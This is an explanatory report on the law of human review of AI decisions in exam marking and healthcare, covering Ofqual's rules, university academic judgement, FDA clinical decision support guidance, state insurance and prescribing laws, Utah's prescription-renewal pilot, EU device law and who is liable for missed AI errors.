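Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the only marker of students' work broke its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that marking decisions require human judgement. It added that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. It also considers that using AI as the only invigilator of a remote exam is unlikely to comply with its rules.

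The ban exempts some automatic marking. Ofqual doesn't count a computer program as AI if human experts have set out exactly how it awards marks and it can't adapt beyond that, so a machine may still mark multiple-choice papers. The system that scores essays in Massachusetts learns from thousands of human scores, so it would probably count as AI. If so, the state's practice for younger pupils, in which people re-read a tenth of the essays, would break Ofqual's rule for the other nine-tenths.

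In July 2026 Ofqual updated its policy on AI. According to the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, the regulatory approach is unchanged. The five objectives, which include fairness and public confidence, are also the same, but the emphasis is different. In 2024 Ofqual called its approach precautionary and stressed the need to avoid untested technology in the most important assessments. It now introduces the policy by saying that responsible use of AI can improve efficiency and promote growth, and it promises to enable "safe AI driven innovation". In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association takes this as a sign that the debate has moved from whether AI belongs in assessment to how exam boards should adopt it.

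Exam boards still have to work out what "sole" means. If an examiner sees the AI's mark, glances at the script and agrees, the AI wasn't formally the only marker. But Ofqual says the rule exists because marking needs human judgement, and an examiner who only glances at a script has hardly exercised any. Ofqual's head, Bauckham, has likewise said that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work using expert judgement. The rule would be clearer if it set out what the examiner has to do.

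JCQ's rule for coursework requires real review because the teacher must read all of the work, although nobody watches the teacher do it.

### Could AI marking cost universities their protection from appeals?

Ofqual's rule doesn't cover university degrees. Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) about how their university has treated them, but under the Higher Education Act 2004 the OIA can't consider the part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. It can't decide that an essay deserved 68 instead of 61, for example, and the courts won't decide that either.

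In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that universities may be putting this protection at risk. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. The protection therefore depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Whether the expert did so is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate.

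In a case the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA found it reasonable to rely more on the marker's account of how they had worked than on an AI detector. Dickinson points out that this defence weakens once a university officially makes AI part of marking, because the marker's account will then include using AI.

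He also sees a conflict between the protection and the reason for buying the software, because lecturers save time by skipping the thinking that makes the mark their own judgement. A lecturer who got through thirty essays in half an hour would find it very hard to persuade the OIA that she had judged each one.

Dickinson's argument is persuasive when lecturers don't read the essays, but less so when they review them carefully. Other people already influence how lecturers mark, as when a lecturer has seen a second marker's comments, and universities still treat the result as academic judgement. A lecturer who reads an essay, considers the AI's mark of 61 and agrees with it has formed a view, even if that mark influenced her. A student would struggle to show otherwise. Even a student who won might gain little, since the natural remedy is for an academic to mark the essay again, and the new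 mark could be the same.

Still, the threat of complaints may encourage better review than a direct order would. A university that wants to keep its protection has a reason to make lecturers record their own mark before seeing the AI's, because that record would be its best evidence.

American courts have a similar principle. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to overturn a university's dismissal of a student who had failed an important exam. It held that judges should respect a genuinely academic decision unless it departs so far from accepted norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". The case predates AI marking, but a student could try to rely on that standard if a professor approved an AI's failing mark without reading the work.

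### American states set a share for people to score

No U.S. federal law sets how many test answers people must score. The Department of Education has mostly offered advice. Its 2023 report on AI in teaching recommended keeping "humans in the loop", and its July 2025 letter about spending federal grants on AI says AI should support teachers without replacing them. Neither document specifies how a teacher should check a grade given by AI.

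Federal law requires states to test pupils regularly with valid and reliable tests, and the department has outside experts review the evidence. Its guide for these reviews suggests that states with automated scoring show how closely the computer's scores match human scores, both overall and for groups such as pupils still learning English. This approach is quite different from the European one. The guide includes little about the person who reviews a score, but the comparisons it suggests can reveal group bias that a reviewer can't see from one essay.

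The states decide how much scoring people do, usually in their testing plans and contracts. Massachusetts has people re-read 10% of answers, and Texas has them score a quarter of written answers, including those the engine scored with the lowest confidence. A fixed share guarantees that people will read some answers, but the faulty Massachusetts scores suggest it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they find.

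Other state rules require a human teacher. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction for a course in place of a human instructor. It doesn't regulate how the instructor checks AI-generated marks.

California has gone further, though not for most schools, because its privacy regulations apply only to businesses above a certain size and so don't cover public schools or non-profit universities. From January 2027, the regulations put duties on businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including admissions and the award of diplomas. A business can avoid these duties by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the European authorities' reading of Article 22.

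### Would it be unlawful to approve every mark unread?

The table applies each rule to a hypothetical teacher who approves every final mark an AI proposes without reading the work. This helps separate rules that require effective review from those that require only a person's presence. The answers are interpretations, and courts have tested few of these rules in education.

| Rule | Would she or her institution break it? |
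|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, if the software let her understand, check and override the marks |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Only if the school had failed to give her the training, authority or support she needed |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, if the marks have serious effects and no exception applies |
| Ofqual's rule on sole marking | Probably, but the rule sets no minimum for what an examiner must do |
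| JCQ's rule on coursework | Yes |
| Academic judgement | No, but the university might lose its protection from complaints |
| State scoring shares in the US | No, for the answers that people don't have to score |

JCQ's rule therefore most clearly requires effective review, followed by the GDPR. The AI Act mostly creates the conditions for review and leaves the school to make sure it happens.

Even the stricter rules are hard to enforce, because someone has to find out what the teacher did. Software logs could show that she approved thirty marks in five minutes, which is too little time to read thirty essays. But if each essay was open for ten minutes, the logs can't show whether she read it closely. A school could learn more by planting wrong marks and counting how many she corrects, though none of these rules requires it to do so.

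## What does the law require of human oversight in healthcare, and who is liable?

American law often accepts a clinician's review in place of another protection. A program may avoid regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check its advice. In California, a clinic doesn't have to tell a patient that an AI wrote a message if a clinician has read it. European device law gives a clinician's review much less weight. American medical boards hold clinicians responsible for errors they miss during review, though doctors' organisations now want developers and hospitals to be held responsible for their part.

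### When is advice a medical device?

Many medical devices need the US Food and Drug Administration's permission before anyone can sell them. Software can be a device too, but a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some programs that advise clinicians. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, list the four criteria, all of which a program must meet:

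1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

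Because of the first criterion, AI that reads X-rays, mammograms or electrocardiograms is a device no matter how carefully a doctor checks its output. Programs that advise patients directly are also devices, because the third criterion covers only advice to professionals. The fourth criterion matters most for language models that suggest diagnoses from written records.

To meet it, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers state which patients the software is for, list the information it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also point out gaps, such as missing or unexpected data. A list of the data used could have helped the physicians in Pakistan whose AI cited an electromyogram they had never received, because the list would not have included one.

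But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can follow all of these recommendations without measuring how many errors clinicians catch. A language model's explanation may also be misleading.

American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but this duty doesn't cover software that meets all four criteria, because it isn't legally a device. Hospitals that use such software have to decide for themselves how to monitor it.

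### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published new guidance on 6 January 2026 and revised it on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, from FDA Law Blog, says the 2022 guidance clearly treated such software as a device, unlike software that offered a list of options. Under the new guidance, such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

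The FDA illustrates the limits of this policy with pairs of similar programs.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | The FDA continues to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and recommends a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |
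| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers must decide for themselves when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". In one of the FDA's examples, software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But the doctor is supposed to check whether they are improbable. If an AI gives only ALS, she has to think of myasthenia gravis herself, whereas a list with it in second place would remind her to consider it.

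The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. It reasons that urgent decisions increase the bias because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the agency for supporting this concern with only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The evidence for automation bias is much better now, but it also casts doubt on the idea that more time solves the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and still did worse with flawed advice, and time pressure didn't make the pathology experts switch to wrong answers more often.

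More changes may follow, since the FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach in principle. The agency is also considering whether to require some devices to show competence in their clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. A competence test would at least measure the AI directly, but not the clinician who is supposed to check it.

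### State laws that require a clinician

States license doctors and regulate many insurers, so they can decide which tasks a clinician must do herself.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The insurer's software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. It can still approve care by itself, which makes sense because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can harm the patient.

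A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial could not have considered all of this, so she would break the Californian law. But the law sets no minimum review time, and it wouldn't have protected Gene Lokken even in California, because federal rules govern Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, those rules have required the plans to consider each patient's circumstances and not to rely on an algorithm that ignores them. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must also review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

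Since July 2026, Arizona has gone further in one respect by requiring an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants insurers to disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed a decision, and supports regular audits of insurers' AI, including after major changes to the model.

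Under California's AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so and explain how to reach a person. The clinic is exempt from both requirements if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message, but the law doesn't set a standard for that review. In Biro's simulation, physicians sent faulty AI drafts unedited. If physicians at a real clinic read such drafts before sending them, the clinic wouldn't have to tell patients that an AI had written them, even though the errors remained.

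There is a reasonable argument for the exemption, since a doctor who reads a draft carefully and agrees with it has made the message her own. But the exemption also gives clinics an incentive to have someone glance at each message just to avoid the disclaimer.

A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis and treatment if they review all records created with it under the state medical board's standards for records. They must also tell patients that they use AI this way, whereas California lets review replace disclosure.

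For some work, a clinician's review isn't enough to make using AI legal. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned AI from communicating therapeutically with clients, even under a licensed therapist's supervision, so a therapist there can't let a chatbot hold a session and read the transcript afterwards. Therapists may use AI for administrative work or to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. Violations can bring fines of up to $10,000.

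In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a related bill, SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Bihorac, reports that Newsom thought the restrictions too broad, partly because they required direct approval of routine screening results. Newsom signed SB 503, which requires developers and the organisations that use their systems to identify and reduce certain risks of bias. The organisations, which can compare many patients, must also keep monitoring for these risks.

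### Utah's plan to reduce review in steps

Utah is testing whether an AI can renew prescriptions with less and less human review. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has temporarily waived state rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then decides whether to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions and is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances.

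The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. The patient numbers come from Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | A random sample |

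In phase two, a physician may find a mistake only after the patient has taken the medicine. On Liu and Liu's scale, the AI would move from preparing an action that a person authorises (A2) to acting without a person approving each case (A3). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes less review, with Doctronic checking only 10% of cases in phase two. The state and the company should settle which account is correct before that phase begins.

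Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Meanwhile, in October, the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's wider programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

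In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, arguing that the pilot was safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. That was a fair answer about phase one, but the pilot's purpose is to remove that review.

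Doctronic's physicians mostly agreed with the AI in the first five months. By the published percentages, out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals and the physicians approved 655 of them immediately. They asked for more information about the other 65, and a second physician then judged about 43 of those renewals appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 280 requests to a physician, who considered 87 of the referrals overly cautious.

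These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the catch rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and a second physician looked at a recommended renewal only if the first had questioned it. This procedure could raise the AI's approval figure from 91% to 97% but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, another 59 renewals would have been in doubt. The state has started an independent review, which should be more informative if its physicians judge the cases without seeing the AI's decision.

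Those physicians would also need more than the AI's notes. The published figures show whether a renewal seemed appropriate given the information the AI collected, so a reviewer couldn't have noticed a kidney problem that the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Such access might improve safety more than a closer reading of the AI's notes.

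Phase one is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of 250 patients suffered a serious error, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. The system may also change before review is reduced. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found some referrals too cautious. The phase one results would then come from an older, more cautious version.

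The pilot's legal position depends partly on the FDA. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either. Utah can't waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### In Europe, advising a doctor is enough to count

EU law takes almost the opposite approach to advisory software. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body must take part in assessing any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale.

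The AI Act builds on these classes. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that device law requires to be independently assessed, or a safety component of one. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms could therefore fall outside device regulation in the United States because a doctor can review its reasoning, but count as high-risk in the EU because a doctor uses its advice.

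The Act also lists some healthcare uses, such as triaging emergency patients, as high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device. The Act's rules for devices are due to apply from August 2028, but they may become weaker before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that most of the high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices. Device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents.

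The UK has no separate AI law for healthcare. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats AI as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The main device regulations date from 2002 and put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can themselves declare that it meets the rules. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use.

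The UK can apply the definition of a medical device more broadly than the United States does. The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can fall outside device regulation, but under NHS England's 2025 guidance, note-taking software that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to count as a device.

In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend new rules. Its call for evidence included a question on how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, healthcare providers and clinicians.

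### Who answers for a missed error?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. Its 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, describes the physician as "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. It also accepts that the physician may be unable to explain how an AI reached its recommendation. Ashoo thinks this made sense in 2024, but that later research has cast doubt on whether physicians can verify what AI tells them.

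The policy doesn't determine the outcome of a lawsuit. A patient who sues an American doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor's care was worse than a reasonably careful doctor would have provided, and that this caused the harm. Missing an AI's error isn't automatically negligent. Most of the physicians in Biro's simulation missed each error, so a doctor could argue that her colleagues would have done no better. That defence is weaker if the error was a misspelt medicine name on her screen.

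The patient may also be able to sue the hospital, which is usually liable for its employees' negligence and can be negligent itself, for instance by ignoring complaints about a tool. Suing the developer is often harder. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under liability law. A manufacturer with a duty to warn of a danger can usually meet that duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The clinician's review can therefore help a developer avoid device regulation and later argue in court that the clinician should have caught the mistake.

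The EU is about to make that argument less useful. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. If a defective AI and a doctor's mistake together injure a patient, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient. A court can also presume that the product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove. The developer may still be able to recover some of the compensation from the hospital under national law.

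### Dividing the responsibility

The AMA published its own framework in October 2026. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the framework covers responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving AI in care. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that physicians, developers and the organisations that use AI each have distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that nobody should expect doctors to protect patients from all of AI's failures, because doctors don't control much of how others build and deploy it.

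Groups representing healthcare providers made a similar case to the FDA that month, arguing that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

Neither proposal is law, and both come from groups whose members would face fewer claims under them. The argument is still good for faults only a developer can find, such as a weakness in the training data. It is less convincing when a hospital chose a tool without testing it on its own patients, or when a doctor signed a document without reading it.

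### California's veto of AB 2575

California's AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding AI-based decision support. It would also have limited a defendant's ability to escape liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026.

The case for the first provision is that a doctor can't use her authority to disagree if she might lose her job for it. A hospital that has paid for a system and encouraged everyone to use it may not welcome staff who often reject its advice. The second provision addressed the unfairness of a company selling a tool as highly accurate and then blaming the doctor for believing it.

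Newsom objected that the protection against retaliation would have made the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. The problem is real, because the commissioner might have to decide whether an override was good medicine before deciding whether the hospital had punished the doctor unfairly. Hospitals also need to be able to correct doctors who ignore good advice. In the later Kenyan trial, experts thought clinicians often responded badly to valid alerts. A later bill could meet Newsom's objection by having a body with medical expertise decide the clinical questions.

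His veto message didn't mention the liability provision, as Bihorac notes, so his view of it is unknown. The main argument against the provision is that a developer or hospital might have to pay for harm caused largely by a careless clinician. A law could address this by letting courts divide the cost among them, while preventing a company from escaping all liability by blaming the clinician.

Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision support informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. California clinicians therefore have a stronger claim to make the decision, but they lack the specific protection that AB 2575 would have given them for disagreeing with the AI.

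### Blame for errors the reviewer couldn't see

Critics say human review can leave clinicians blamed for a system they barely control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* applies her idea to medicine, using the example of the experiment in which a biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. The experiment shows how a clinician could have to answer for a fault that someone else built into the software, though it didn't examine who took the blame.

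Whether the criticism is fair depends on the error. The table covers five cases described earlier. The answers are interpretations and don't come from a court or the original researchers.

| Error | Could the reviewer have seen it? | Who could best have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt medicine in a draft message | Yes, on the screen | The clinician or the developer |
| Diagnosis based on a test nobody supplied | Yes, by checking the patient's notes | The clinician or the developer |
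| AI that gradually stops working | Sometimes | The hospital or the developer |
| Scores that are too low for one group | Not from a single file | The developer or the hospital |
| Wrong denial signed in 1.2 seconds | Not in that time | The insurer |

The criticism is strongest in the last three cases. Disciplining the clinician would be unfair. It would also do little for later patients, because the people who could fix the problem would have less reason to do so. In the first two cases, some responsibility gives her a reason to read carefully. If she could never be at fault for an AI's error, approving everything unread would be her quickest and safest option.

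A patient can receive compensation without the reviewer being blamed. In England, the NHS usually pays negligence claims against its hospitals, so the individual doctor doesn't, although her professional regulator can still investigate her. A patient can therefore receive money even if most of the fault lies in how the hospital organised the review.

Courts and regulators still need to know what the reviewer saw, how long she had, and whether she could have stopped the AI's decision from taking effect. Many systems may not record enough of this. After the infant's death at the Kenyan clinic, Penda couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the red alerts. Without such a record, neither a clinician nor a patient's family can prove whether the clinician ignored a warning or never received it.
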